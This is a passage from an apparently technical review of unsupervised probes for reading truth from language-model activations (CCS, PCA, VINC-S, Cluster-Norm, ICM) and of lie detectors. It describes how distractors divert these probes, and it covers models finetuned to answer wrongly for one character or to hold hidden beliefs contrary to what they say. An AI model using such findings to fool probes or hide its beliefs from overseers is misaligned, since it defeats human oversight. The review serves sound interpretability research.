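A single statement of Alice's opinion was enough to make the probes on Chinchilla and the original T5 track her opinion. On T5-FLAN-XXL, one statement was not enough, so the researchers added more, such as "She says it's clearly positive". They varied the number of statements from none to seven, and the probes eventually tracked her opinion on this model too. They suspect that instruction training made the model more robust. The comparison with the original T5 supports this, since the two models have the same architecture, but it is only one pair of models. The researchers also suspected that repetition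 would make the company experiment work on T5-FLAN-XXL, but they did not test this.

### Low loss on simple facts

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether CCS works on the sort of statement that people use to explain it. They trained CCS probes on short factual sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", without adding a distractor to the prompts.

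They took sentences from two datasets by Azaria and Mitchell, one about scientific facts and one about companies, and wrote negated versions of some of them. About half of the original sentences were true, as were about half of the negations. The model was LLaMA 30B, which has 33 billion parameters and 60 layers. They tried several types of probe and various settings, with similar results, and reported figures for a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units.

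| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, plain statements | Average output, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

The losses were close to zero, far below the 0.2 of a probe that always outputs 0.4. Yet accuracy was between 50% and 57% across all training runs, and 50% is the lowest possible score when the researcher uses whichever reading of the direction is more accurate.

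The average outputs in layers 56 and 60 show that the probes had learned to recognise negation. They gave nearly every plain statement a value close to 1 and nearly every negated statement a value close to 0. This satisfies both terms of the loss, because exactly one sentence in each pair contains a "not", but it gives the right answer only when the plain statement is true. Layer 52 is harder to interpret. The confidence term there was only 0.002, so most pairs must contain an output close to 0. The averages of 0.389 and 0.601 therefore suggest that the probe divided the pairs into two groups by some other feature unrelated to truth.

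In layers 56 and 60, the probes could still distinguish negated statements from plain ones. Mean subtraction should have prevented this failure, and Levinstein and Herrmann had subtracted the means and divided by the standard deviations, as Burns and colleagues did. The probes' hidden layer may be part of the reason, because mean subtraction protects a linear probe far better than a flexible one. Suppose that, along some direction, a quarter of the plain statements lie at −3 and the rest at +1, while three quarters of the negated ones lie at −1 and the rest at +3. Both groups have a mean of zero and a variance of 3, so normalisation only rescales them by the same factor. A linear probe can't separate the two groups with a single boundary, but a network with a hidden layer can give high outputs at −3 and +1 and low outputs at −1 and +3.

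Another possible explanation for the low accuracy is that the model may not have encoded the truth of the negated sentences in a readable form. Levinstein and Herrmann had also trained supervised probes, following a method of Azaria and Mitchell. Probes trained on the other topics were right on 81% to 83% of the plain scientific statements but only 37% to 41% of the negated ones. Adding the plain scientific statements and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to between 53% and 60%. These probes were tested on a different set of negations from any they were trained on, so their accuracy isn't a true ceiling for CCS. A supervised probe trained and tested on pairs from the same datasets would provide one, but the CCS results don't include this comparison. If that ceiling were also near 60%, the experiment would provide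 little evidence about whether CCS can distinguish truth from other features.

The result still shows that a low loss is not evidence that the method succeeded. According to the earlier theorems, probes unrelated to truth can have a loss near zero, and here ordinary training produced several such probes.

### A professor, a fact-checker and a comment section

Canavan and colleagues returned to distractors in 2026 with a wider set of methods and more realistic data. They imagine a researcher who has unlabelled examples of a hard task, labelled examples of a much easier one, and a pretrained model with no further training. The distractor experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. During training, no method could use information about which distractors the data contained or how many answers were correct. The team used labels to measure accuracy on separate test questions and to train supervised methods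 that served as ceilings.

The unsupervised methods included CCS and PCA on pair differences. Another method used only prompting, giving the model its own answers as worked examples over several rounds. Canavan and colleagues also trained a probe on labelled comparisons of numbers, hoping it would transfer to harder questions, and tested ensembles of probes and mixtures of labelled and unlabelled training.

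Their first task used the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Each prompt contained a problem, one right and one wrong solution, and the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. The model had to judge the claim. The researchers then altered the prompts in one of three ways, each time favouring or marking one of the two solutions at random:

- A sentence reported that a professor had given the same numerical answer as the chosen solution.
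- The chosen solution had different punctuation, for example exclamation marks in place of full stops.
- The chosen solution was in the past or future tense, while the other remained in the present.

Adding the professor lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Changing the punctuation kept most methods within five points of their original accuracy, and changing the tense kept most within two. Evidently, pairs can differ in many ways without much loss of accuracy.

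Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor lowered accuracy the most because agreement with a character is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. They call this a hypothesis, and the drop in accuracy alone can't establish it, because salience is supposed to explain that drop. One could test it by measuring how much each alteration contributes to the variance of the pair differences before training any probe.

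The professor's answer also differs from an exclamation mark in that it is normally evidence about which solution is right. An 8-billion-parameter model that has to judge a solution without working through it may be unsure, so it would be sensible to give weight to an expert's answer. The professor was right only half the time, but the model could not learn that from a single prompt. If the model did give weight to the professor, a probe that measured its best estimate of the truth would lose accuracy too. The experiment shows that the methods become less accurate when a misleading expert appears, but it is harder to tell whether they were diverted from the model's estimate of the truth or followed that estimate as it changed.

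In the other two tasks, the competing features came from the data. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement had labels for factual correctness and political stance, which were uncorrelated. The researchers asked about both in otherwise similar prompts. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, all methods gave answers that matched the stance labels better than the correctness labels. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes still gave answers that matched the stance labels better.

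Asking both questions about the same statements makes this a stronger test than a single low accuracy would be, because it shows that the methods could recover one property of the political statements and weren't simply bad at classifying them. The prompt should have determined which property they recovered, but it didn't.

The method that only prompts the model, without using its activations, also failed, so Llama 3.1 8B may have had little information about whether the statements were correct. It is often hard to tell whether a politician quoted the right budget figure, while the politician's leaning tends to be obvious from the wording. The model's estimate of correctness may also be politically biased, so that it represents statements from one side as more likely to be true. A probe could then read the estimate accurately and still produce answers that follow political lines.

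Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, gave a similar result. The researchers paired each comment with a claim such as "This comment is toxic" or "This comment is sexually explicit". The methods did well on toxicity, but their answers about sexual explicitness matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels. This held for every unsupervised method and every method trained on easy labelled questions, except the one that repeatedly prompted the model with its own answers. Missing knowledge is a less plausible explanation here, because each comment contains everything needed to judge whether it is sexually explicit.

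### Were the distractors planted?

A natural objection to the 2023 experiments is that the researchers created the failures themselves. It is unsurprising that a clustering method finds "Banana" when someone has added it to half of a dataset, and a user of CCS could avoid the problem by not adding such a word. The objection also applies to Alice and, to a lesser extent, to the professor in the mathematics prompts.

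Much of this objection does not apply to LIAR and Civil Comments, because political leaning and toxicity were already in the texts. Some of the options in COPA were also unpleasant to begin with, which earlier drew the first direction away from the right answer. T5's focus on companies also arose under an ordinary prompt. The prompts for LIAR and Civil Comments named the property that the researcher wanted, which is about as much as a user without labels could do. Canavan and colleagues call most of their datasets a significant improvement in realism over those of 2023, and this seems fair for these two.

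But they chose these datasets for features already known to cause trouble in language models, such as political bias and deference to a user's views. They also used data in which stance and correctness were uncorrelated, so that the results would show when a method followed the wrong feature. This design suits a stress test, but it can't be used to estimate how often a method would fail on a new task.

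The datasets of the original CCS paper have the opposite limitation. Burns and colleagues chose standard benchmarks, and on many of these the right answer was prominent enough for the methods to find it. Neither collection is a sample of the tasks for which people would need an unsupervised method. In the experiments, ordinary features of text diverted these methods, even when the model was prompted for something else, but we don't know on what share of natural tasks this happens. To estimate that share, researchers would need a representative set of such tasks with known correct answers, and the most important tasks don't have them.

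### Lie detectors on the models of 2026

The newest model in the published distractor tests of CCS appears to be Llama 3.1, from 2024. Work on newer models has moved towards lie detectors, most of which are probes trained with labels. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) compared four detectors on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt gave the models a reason to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, so larger models don't seem to make truth harder to read in general. But on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, every detector based on activations or output probabilities performed much worse.

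In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested existing probes on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. This is the closest thing to a distractor experiment on a model released in 2026, the year Gemma 4 31B came out. They didn't test CCS, but one of the probes, designed by Zou and colleagues, uses PCA on pair differences. Each pair contains the same true statement, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be untruthful. The researcher knows which instruction is which, so the method isn't unsupervised in the way CCS is.

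The main test is a successor to the Alice experiments. The models played 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Von Klinski and colleagues then placed both the character's false answer and the model's normal, correct answer after the same character prompt, and measured how well each probe ranked the correct answer above the false one. Three further tests set truth against a single rival feature:

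- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer the more probable continuation.
- **Character's belief.** The prompt mentions that a character privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The wrong answer has them and the right answer doesn't.

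The table gives AUROC values for Llama 3.3 70B. A value near zero means that a probe almost always ranks the wrong answer higher.

| Probe | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on differences between instructions | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Supervised, simple facts | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Supervised, simple facts and forced wrong answers | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

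The character's private belief didn't divert the PCA probe at all, a better result than the Alice experiments would suggest. On the compliance test, however, the probe scored the wrong answer higher in about 93% of comparisons, probably because of its training pairs. A true statement complies with an instruction to be honest and violates an instruction to be untruthful, so the two texts in every pair differ in compliance as well as honesty, and PCA can't separate the two.

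The supervised probe in the second row also preferred compliant wrong answers, even though it learned from correctly labelled statements about cities and translations, because its training data had no examples in which truth and compliance conflicted. The third probe, which von Klinski and colleagues designed, does much better because its training data include questions that the model was told to answer incorrectly, with each answer labelled by whether it is correct. To construct such examples, a researcher has to know the right answers and suspect the particular distractor in advance.

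The failures under a character prompt recurred on both Gemma models and were often worse than on Llama. On Gemma 4, one supervised probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "Did you lie?", passed all three single-feature tests almost perfectly. But its AUROC was 0.171 when the correct and false answers followed the same character prompt, so another, unidentified feature must have caused this failure.

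## Where human judgement enters: sign, layer, prompt and benchmark

On Gemma 4, one lie detector ranked the false answer above the correct one in about 83% of comparisons. Reversing its direction would have made it right in those comparisons, but its user would have needed some correct answers to know to reverse it. Unsupervised methods are meant for questions where nobody has correct answers. Studies of CCS use labels or someone's judgement to choose the sign and to make several other choices that the loss does not determine.

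### Which end means "true"?

A probe and its reverse have the same loss, so Burns and colleagues score each test set under both readings and report the higher accuracy. Random guessing therefore scores slightly above 50%. On a test of 400 two-choice questions, guessing typically gets about eight more or eight fewer than 200 right, so the better reading gets about 208 right, or 52%. On COPA, which has only 200 test questions, the better reading would score about 53%.

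That bonus matters only when the probe's accuracy is near chance. For a probe that is right on 70% of the questions, the labels supply just one yes-or-no decision for the whole dataset, and a handful of labels would usually be enough to make it. A majority vote over 11 labelled questions picks the right reading about 92% of the time, and a vote over 21 does so about 97% of the time. If the probe is right on only 55% of the questions, a vote over 21 picks the right reading only about 68% of the time.

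However, the labels have to come from the same kind of question the direction will be used on, because a direction can point from false to true for some questions and from true to false for others. The polarity-sensitive direction reverses between affirmative and negated statements, and the probes that followed Alice reversed between companies and other topics. Labels for easy questions could therefore give the wrong sign for hard ones. Choosing whichever sign scores better on each test set would hide this problem.

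*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) usually fixes the probe's sign on labelled questions like those used in training, and keeps that sign when testing the probe on other questions. This test is stricter because a direction that reverses on those other questions will score below chance.

### Finding the sign with "and" and "or"

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues propose a way to find the sign without labels. Suppose CCS puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "Paris is in Spain" in the other. If the grouping is right, one statement is true and the other is false, so "Cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" must be false, and the same sentence with "or" must be true. The false group is therefore the one where the probe puts the "and" sentence.

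The idea can work even when the probe makes many errors. Suppose that half of the statements are true and that the probe groups 70% of them correctly, with independent errors. When it puts two statements in different groups, one is true and the other false 58% of the time, which makes their conjunction false. Both are false another 21% of the time, so 79% of these conjunctions are false. If the probe also groups 70% of conjunctions correctly, each one indicates the correct sign about 62% of the time, and a majority vote over a hundred of them would almost always give the correct sign.

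If the probe is at chance on conjunctions, adding more of them will not help. Burns and colleagues present the method as working in principle if the model can handle conjunctions, but the direction the probe uses for simple statements must also work for conjunctions. *CCS on compound sentences*, a post about some 500 evaluations of CCS probes, gives reason to doubt that it does. It reports that in Llama 2 70B, probes trained on simple sentences are unlikely to keep their performance on compound ones, and vice versa, though Llama 3 70B showed some transfer.

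Mean subtraction is also a problem if every conjunction joins a true statement to a false one. All the conjunctions are then false, so centring them separately removes truth along with the answer word. Adding the "or" sentences would balance true and false sentences, but every true sentence would then contain "or" and every false one "and", so the probe could respond to the connecting word instead of truth. Joining statements at random would be safer, because about a quarter of the conjunctions would then be true.

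*Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023) used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. This has not become standard practice. Farquhar and colleagues, Mallen and colleagues, and Canavan and colleagues all used labels to choose the sign, so their results show how well the methods do when someone supplies the sign.

### The choice of layer

A language model with 80 layers produces 80 sets of activations, and a truth direction may be easy to find in some and absent from others. The table shows how researchers chose layers in four studies.

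| Study | Rule for the sign | Rule for the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Higher accuracy on the test set | Last layer; encoder or decoder by lower loss |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Higher accuracy | Layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla; encoder output in T5 |
| Mallen and colleagues | Better fit to labelled validation questions | Earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best one on labelled validation questions |
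| Canavan and colleagues | Higher AUROC | Layer where CCS did best on unmodified GSM8K |

The rule in the first row chooses a layer without labels, but it did not choose the best one. Burns and colleagues found that CCS was more accurate on the middle layers of T5 and UnifiedQA than on the last layers. Their rule also selected UnifiedQA's encoder over its decoder, which made little difference with ordinary prompts, where the encoder reached 82.1% accuracy and the decoder 81.0%.

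Mallen and colleagues define "nearly as well" with a formula. A layer qualifies if

AUROC − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5).

If the best layer reaches 0.90, they take the earliest layer that reaches at least 0.88. They prefer early layers because probes on late ones sometimes reproduced the model's output when it was wrong. That is a sensible reason, but they could notice the problem only because they knew the right answers to the questions the model got wrong.

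Trying many layers also raises the score that guessing can reach. If a researcher tests 32 layers on the same 400 questions, using whichever sign scores higher for each, and keeps the best layer, random answers would score about 56%. Errors at neighbouring layers tend to overlap, so the actual increase is smaller, and scoring the chosen layer and sign on a separate test set removes it.

Farquhar and colleagues compared layers in Chinchilla and found their results not very sensitive to the choice, though layer 30 was often a good one. The probes followed Alice's stated opinion at every layer tested, so choosing a better layer would not have prevented this.

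### Three prompts for TruthfulQA

The prompt is harder to settle, because a question can be worded in so many ways. Burns and colleagues mostly avoided the choice by training on all their prompts for a dataset and averaging the results. But when they tested how few contrast pairs CCS needs, they trained on a single prompt for each model and dataset, using labels to find the one with the highest zero-shot accuracy. The successes with only one or a few pairs, which they cite as evidence that truth is salient, therefore came from favourable prompts.

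Farquhar and colleagues studied the effect of the prompt on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. They attached a true or a false answer to each question at random and asked whether it was true or false. They used three versions of the prompt:

- The plain version contains only the question, the answer and the request to judge it.
- The literal version begins with instructions to interpret each question literally and to avoid common myths.
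- The professor version presents the same instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith.

The wording of the instructions comes from TruthfulQA, which had found that it improved models' answers. It was not written to produce a particular result.

On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods were less accurate with the plain prompt than with the literal and professor prompts, and the difference was largest for PCA and k-means. True and false answers also formed clearer clusters in the activations with the literal and professor prompts. The differences were less regular on the other models. On T5, the methods were mostly at chance with every prompt, while on T5-FLAN-XXL, k-means was clearly more accurate with the professor prompt.

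Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge should give the same results whether or not the model is told to read the questions literally. This seems too strict, because a model asked whether black cats bring bad luck might reasonably take the question to be about folklore, and the instruction would then change which answer counts as true. CCS also requires the model to evaluate the statement while processing it, as its inventors acknowledged, and an instruction to be careful may make the model do so.

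Their other conclusion still holds despite this reply. All three prompts are reasonable but lead to probes of different accuracy, and neither the loss nor the idea of consistency gives a reason to prefer one. A user can compare the results and keep the best prompt only if labels are available. Without them, the user might guess that the careful instructions are better, but that is a judgement about how language models respond to text.

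Using several prompts at once doesn't reliably help. Farquhar and colleagues tried it and saw no major effect. A single prompt was slightly worse on BoolQ for two of the three models and slightly better on film reviews for Chinchilla.

### From Amazon reviews to other tasks

A user could choose the sign, layer and prompt using questions with known answers, then keep those choices for the hard questions. Canavan and colleagues chose the layer this way, using ordinary school mathematics problems, and kept it for their other tests. This assumes that choices that work on one kind of question also work on another, and the 2022 paper contains some evidence that they do.

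Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each of their ten datasets and tested it on each of the others. On most datasets, the transferred probes were competitive with probes trained on the dataset itself. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, compared with 71.2% without transfer. They suspect that easy tasks make good training data because right and wrong answers differ more clearly in the activations.

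The consistency requirement alone gives no reason to expect such transfer. Transfer also rules out some simple distractors. For example, a probe that had learned that "positive" is right more often than "negative" could not use that pattern when the answers are "Yes" and "No".

The transfer test was easier than what a user with hard questions would face. Burns and colleagues centred the activations separately for each dataset, including the one they tested on, and all their datasets had balanced labels. They also chose whichever sign worked better on each test set, so the transferred probe supplied only the direction, not the centre or the sign. A direction that pointed towards true answers on film reviews and towards false ones on news topics would have counted as a success on both.

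Transfer between benchmarks also can't show whether a direction tracks truth or what a sensible reader would say, because people wrote the answer keys and standard benchmarks mostly leave out questions that people get wrong.

### A prefix of absurd answers

A more direct test is to make the model's answers worse and see whether the probe's accuracy also falls. Burns and colleagues began each prompt with seven questions and absurd answers, such as that human life expectancy in the United States is ten years and that the square root of a banana is 42. They hoped the model would imitate these mistakes in its output while its activations still represented the right answer. The table shows accuracy with and without the prefix.

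| Model | Calibrated zero-shot, no prefix | With prefix | CCS, no prefix | With prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 65.6% | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 75.5% | 78.5% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 59.2% | 61.7% | 61.2% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 56.0% | 71.5% | 73.2% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 70.9% | 82.1% | 83.8% |

The result on UnifiedQA looks as hoped, with the model's own accuracy falling by 9.5 points and that of CCS rising by 1.7. But on the other four models, the prefix changed zero-shot accuracy by only +0.2 points on average, so there was hardly any misleading output for CCS to resist, and the evidence that it can do so comes from UnifiedQA alone.

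It is also unclear whether the prefix misled UnifiedQA because its answers were wrong. Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, and they suggest that both may lower accuracy simply because they differ from the model's usual input. They did find signs of imitation. Without the prefix, "positive" and "negative" were the model's most probable next words after film reviews. With it, many of the most probable words were numbers, as were several of the prefix's answers. Predicting a number after a film review is a failure to do the task, which is different from calling a good review bad.

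The choice of activations also affected the outcome. CCS kept its accuracy on UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the text. On the decoder, which produces the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the model's own answers. The same experiment on the decoder alone would have suggested that CCS loses accuracy when the model's answers do.

Another test in the CCS paper gives better evidence that CCS can find information missing from the output. It used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words. The model was given Amazon reviews with nothing masked, and the label appeared in a sentence before each review. There is little reason to expect the output at the end of such a text to contain the answer. Calibrated answers from the output were right 71.6% of the time, and CCS was right 93.7%. The test covers only one dataset, about sentiment, the kind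 of task on which unsupervised methods do best.

### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

In 2022, Burns and colleagues knew of no setup for testing CCS on a model that lies, and they proposed such a test as future work. Mallen and colleagues built something close to it. They finetuned 96 models, one for each pairing of eight base models (410 million to 12 billion parameters) with 12 datasets. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when the name is "Bob". In addition problems with "Bob", for example, the model accepts a result only if the first digit is one too high, so for 22 + 59 it rejects 81 and accepts 91.

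In the main test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, in prompts with Alice, and tested them on the hardest quarter, in prompts with Bob. To measure how far each probe got from Bob's answers toward the correct ones, they compared its AUROC with two limits. The lower limit, 0.53 on average, came from a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the upper limit, 0.87, came from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The table shows what share of the gap between these limits each kind of probe recovered.

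| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on pair differences | 54% | 36% |
| Best supervised probe | 75% | not applicable |

The best supervised probe was a logistic regression on contrast pairs. The other four supervised probes recovered between 60% and 72%, so every supervised probe did better on average than either unsupervised one. The 89% in the paper's abstract is what the best supervised probe, not CCS, recovered when the test included Bob's easier questions.

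An average recovery of 54% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71. This is still a success for CCS and PCA, since the model was giving Bob's wrong answers. Recovery varied widely between tasks, though. On sentiment, CCS recovered 93% of the gap, about as much as the best supervised probe. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, CCS recovered 35%, while the supervised probe recovered 86%.

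The second column matters more for an unsupervised method, because someone without labels would have to train CCS on all the questions, without knowing which are easy or which prompts bring out wrong answers. When CCS was trained this way, its recovery fell to 15%, even though Mallen and colleagues used correct labels to choose the sign. They conclude that the methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". The first column relied on human judgement to select easy questions and a character for whom the model answers truthfully.

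The names may be one cause of the drop. When a dataset contains both characters, "Alice" and "Bob" can have the same effect as "Banana" and "Shed". The full dataset also contains harder questions, for which the model may separate right and wrong answers less clearly, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the names.

One advantage of CCS and PCA was that their performance on Bob's hard questions was closely related to their performance on Alice's easy ones, and they rarely switched to following the model's output. Supervised probes that did well for Alice were less predictable, especially on late layers. Mallen and colleagues see this predictability as the most useful property of the unsupervised methods, because a user could check a probe on trusted questions and have more reason to rely on it elsewhere, although the check needs labels.

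Changing the prompt wording removed much of this success. On Mistral 7B, Mallen and colleagues compared a single template with a mixture of at least ten, assigned to questions at random. In a third version, they kept the mixture but ended every prompt with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?" They trained all the probes in this table on Alice's easy questions.

| Probe | One template | Mixed templates | Mixed, with a common ending |
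|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 67% | −1% | 52% |
| PCA on pair differences | 59% | 6% | 64% |
| Supervised, contrast pairs | 87% | 83% | 65% |

With mixed templates, the unsupervised probes recovered almost nothing, while the supervised probe performed about as well as before. The activations therefore still contained the information, but a probe needed labels to find it. Adding the common ending restored most of the unsupervised probes' performance, but that ending also told the model to consider whether the statement was correct, which is the property the probes were supposed to discover.

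## Whether stronger constraints single out truth

A probe that measures truth should give the same answer to a question however it is worded. The unsupervised probes on Mistral 7B failed this test, recovering almost nothing once the prompt templates varied. One possible fix is to require this consistency during training. Several groups have tried to improve unsupervised methods in this way, by requiring a second property that truth has and that they hoped distractors lack.

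### The same answer in other words

In 2023, a team at EleutherAI and elsewhere added paraphrase invariance to PCA on pair differences. EleutherAI's *VINC-S* (Belrose, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that a consistent person who believes "Cats are mammals" should believe "A cat is a kind of mammal" about as strongly. The method needs several wordings of every statement and of its negation.

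For any direction, write z̄⁺ for a statement's average score over all its wordings, and z̄⁻ for the average score of its negation. VINC-S chooses the direction that maximises

α·[Var(z̄⁺) + Var(z̄⁻)] − β·S − 2γ·Cov(z̄⁺, z̄⁻) + σ·G.

The first term rewards large variance, and the third rewards opposite scores for a statement and its negation. S is how much scores vary between wordings of the same statement. G measures how far apart the averages of labelled true and false statements lie, and setting σ to zero removes G. Like PCA, the method has an exact solution, an eigenvector of a matrix.

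Extending the earlier example, in which a distractor had three times the scale of truth, shows what the new term can do. The extended example has a third feature that depends only on wording, such as whether the sentence is formal, and has twice the scale of truth. Half of the wordings of each statement are formal, α, β and γ are 1, and σ is 0.

| Feature, multiplied by the answer word | PCA on pair differences | VINC-S |
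|---|---|---|
| Right answer (truth) | 4 | 4 |
| Distractor | 36 | 36 |
| Formality | 16 | −8 |

PCA ranks formality above truth, and VINC-S ranks it below. The distractor keeps its value when someone rewords the statement, as do a politician's leaning, the sentiment of an answer and the opinion of a character in the prompt.

The theorems about the CCS loss lead to the same conclusion. Four questions with five wordings each make 20 pairs, which allow about a million labellings with zero loss. Requiring the same answer for every wording of a question reduces these to 16, the same number as for four questions with one wording each.

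Belrose and colleagues tested VINC-S on the models trained to answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob. They fitted VINC-S on Alice's easy questions, tested it on Bob's harder ones and used labels to choose the direction's sign. Averaged over all layers, with prompts that shared a common template, the best VINC-S settings reached an AUROC of 0.648. The direction from the average false statement to the average true one, which uses only labels, reached 0.630, and a version of VINC-S close to PCA on pair differences reached 0.611.

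The team reported that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful", and all the effects were small. Variance turned out to be important, although the team had suspected it would be useless because nothing about truth requires it. The negation-consistency term lowered performance across layers, even though it has a logical justification. All the best settings included variance and left out negation consistency. The pairs still had a use, since the team scored each question by the difference between its two texts.

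Belrose and colleagues call the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful. One weakness they note in the test is that they read the activations at the answer word, a position the models were not finetuned on. They still think paraphrase invariance is worth trying again on more capable models, which are more likely to recognise that two sentences mean the same thing.

### Centring within groups

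Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, try to remove the distractor before training the probe. They average the two activations of each pair, cluster these averages, and then centre and rescale the "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each cluster. They then run CCS or PCA as usual.

In the "Banana" and "Shed" example, the distractor was the product of the answer word and the added word. Averaging the two texts of a pair cancels the answer word and everything multiplied by it, including truth and the distractor, but leaves the added word. If the algorithm sorts the averages into "Banana" and "Shed" groups, the added word is constant within each group. The distractor then makes the same difference in every pair in a group, so subtracting the group's means removes it.

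Centring within groups works only if the groups don't also separate the questions by their right answers. Laurito and colleagues assume that the average of a pair contains no information about knowledge, which they say seems to hold in practice but may need more study. The assumption could fail if the model encodes the right answer separately from the answer word. The right answer is the same for both texts in a pair, so it would remain in the average. For a film review, the right answer is whether the review is positive, which a model could easily encode before it reaches the answer. If each group held only positive or only negative reviews, its label balance would be 100% or 0%, and centring within it would remove truth along with the distractor.

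The table shows accuracies on Mistral-7B. The first four rows use film reviews, and the last four use CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements that includes many common misconceptions.

| Prompt | Method | Ordinary centring | Centring within groups | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Two random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
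| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Plain question | CCS | 66% | 65% | 81% |
| Plain question | PCA | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| Professor's instructions | CCS | 76% | 76% | 81% |
| Professor's instructions | PCA | 79% | 79% | 81% |

In the experiment with random words, centring within groups closes more than half of the gap to the accuracy of a supervised probe, and five other models showed a similar benefit. In the experiment with Alice's opinion, it helps CCS a great deal but PCA hardly at all. Part of the CCS gain may come from removing something other than her opinion, because on Mistral, most CCS probes under ordinary centring were near chance on sentiment but few followed Alice. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the experiment in which Alice deliberately gives wrong answers about companies. In their attempt, CCS was accurate on three models with either kind of centring.

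The method did not change the effect of careful instructions. Laurito and colleagues expected this, because these prompts contain no distractor that divides the questions into groups. They state that their method does not distinguish a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates for a character.

Clustering can miss even a deliberately added distractor. Canavan and colleagues applied the method to mathematics problems in which a professor agreed with a randomly chosen solution, and found no appreciable improvement for CCS or PCA. This is probably because the professor named a different number in each problem. The word "banana" gives half the prompts something in common, but prompts in which the professor agrees with the first solution share no particular word, so the clustering algorithm may not find them. It may also miss a feature that varies by degree, such as how popular an opinion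 is.

The method also doesn't rule out truth multiplied by the distractor, as its equations show. A probe that followed this product would be right on all the "Banana" questions and wrong on all the "Shed" questions, or the reverse.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), the method that reached 80% on the blog posts, adds a requirement that links different questions. Wen and colleagues look for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. This requirement, which they call mutual predictability, is meant to favour labels that follow a single concept the model understands.

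The search begins with a few randomly labelled examples. It then takes one new example at a time, shows the model the examples labelled so far, and either adds the new one to the set or leaves it out. The labels also have to satisfy simple rules of logic. For example, two solutions to the same problem can't both be right if they give different numbers.

If the labels only had to be predictable from one another, the method could label every claim "true". The logical rules are meant to block such solutions. For example, "response A is better than response B" and "response B is better than response A" must receive different labels. But the rule "the longer response is better" also satisfies this requirement, and a model that had seen enough examples could predict the remaining labels. The method therefore finds truth only if truth is the concept that makes the labels most predictable to that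 model.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, report that the method is competitive with training on human labels for common misconceptions, school mathematics, and judgements of which response is more helpful. For the misconceptions, which come from TruthfulQA, the method's logical rules relied on the correct labels. According to Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, the rules require two answers to the same question to receive the same label if their correct labels match, and different labels if they don't. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and its wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. A model that is sure that London is wrong must then label Rome and Moscow wrong too. The correct labels therefore determine how each question's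 answers are grouped, and the method only has to decide which group is true.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the method with its published code. On the helpfulness data, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the run had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%. They confirmed with Wen and colleagues that their settings matched the originals, and they mention other researchers who had similar problems. Stopping each run when accuracy peaked would have avoided the decline, but identifying the peak requires correct labels to compare against.

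### How much random labels achieve

Shrivastava and colleagues tested simpler methods on the same datasets to find out which parts of ICM matter. The simplest method, putting a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt, recovered between 53% and 93% of the gap between the model's accuracy without examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones.

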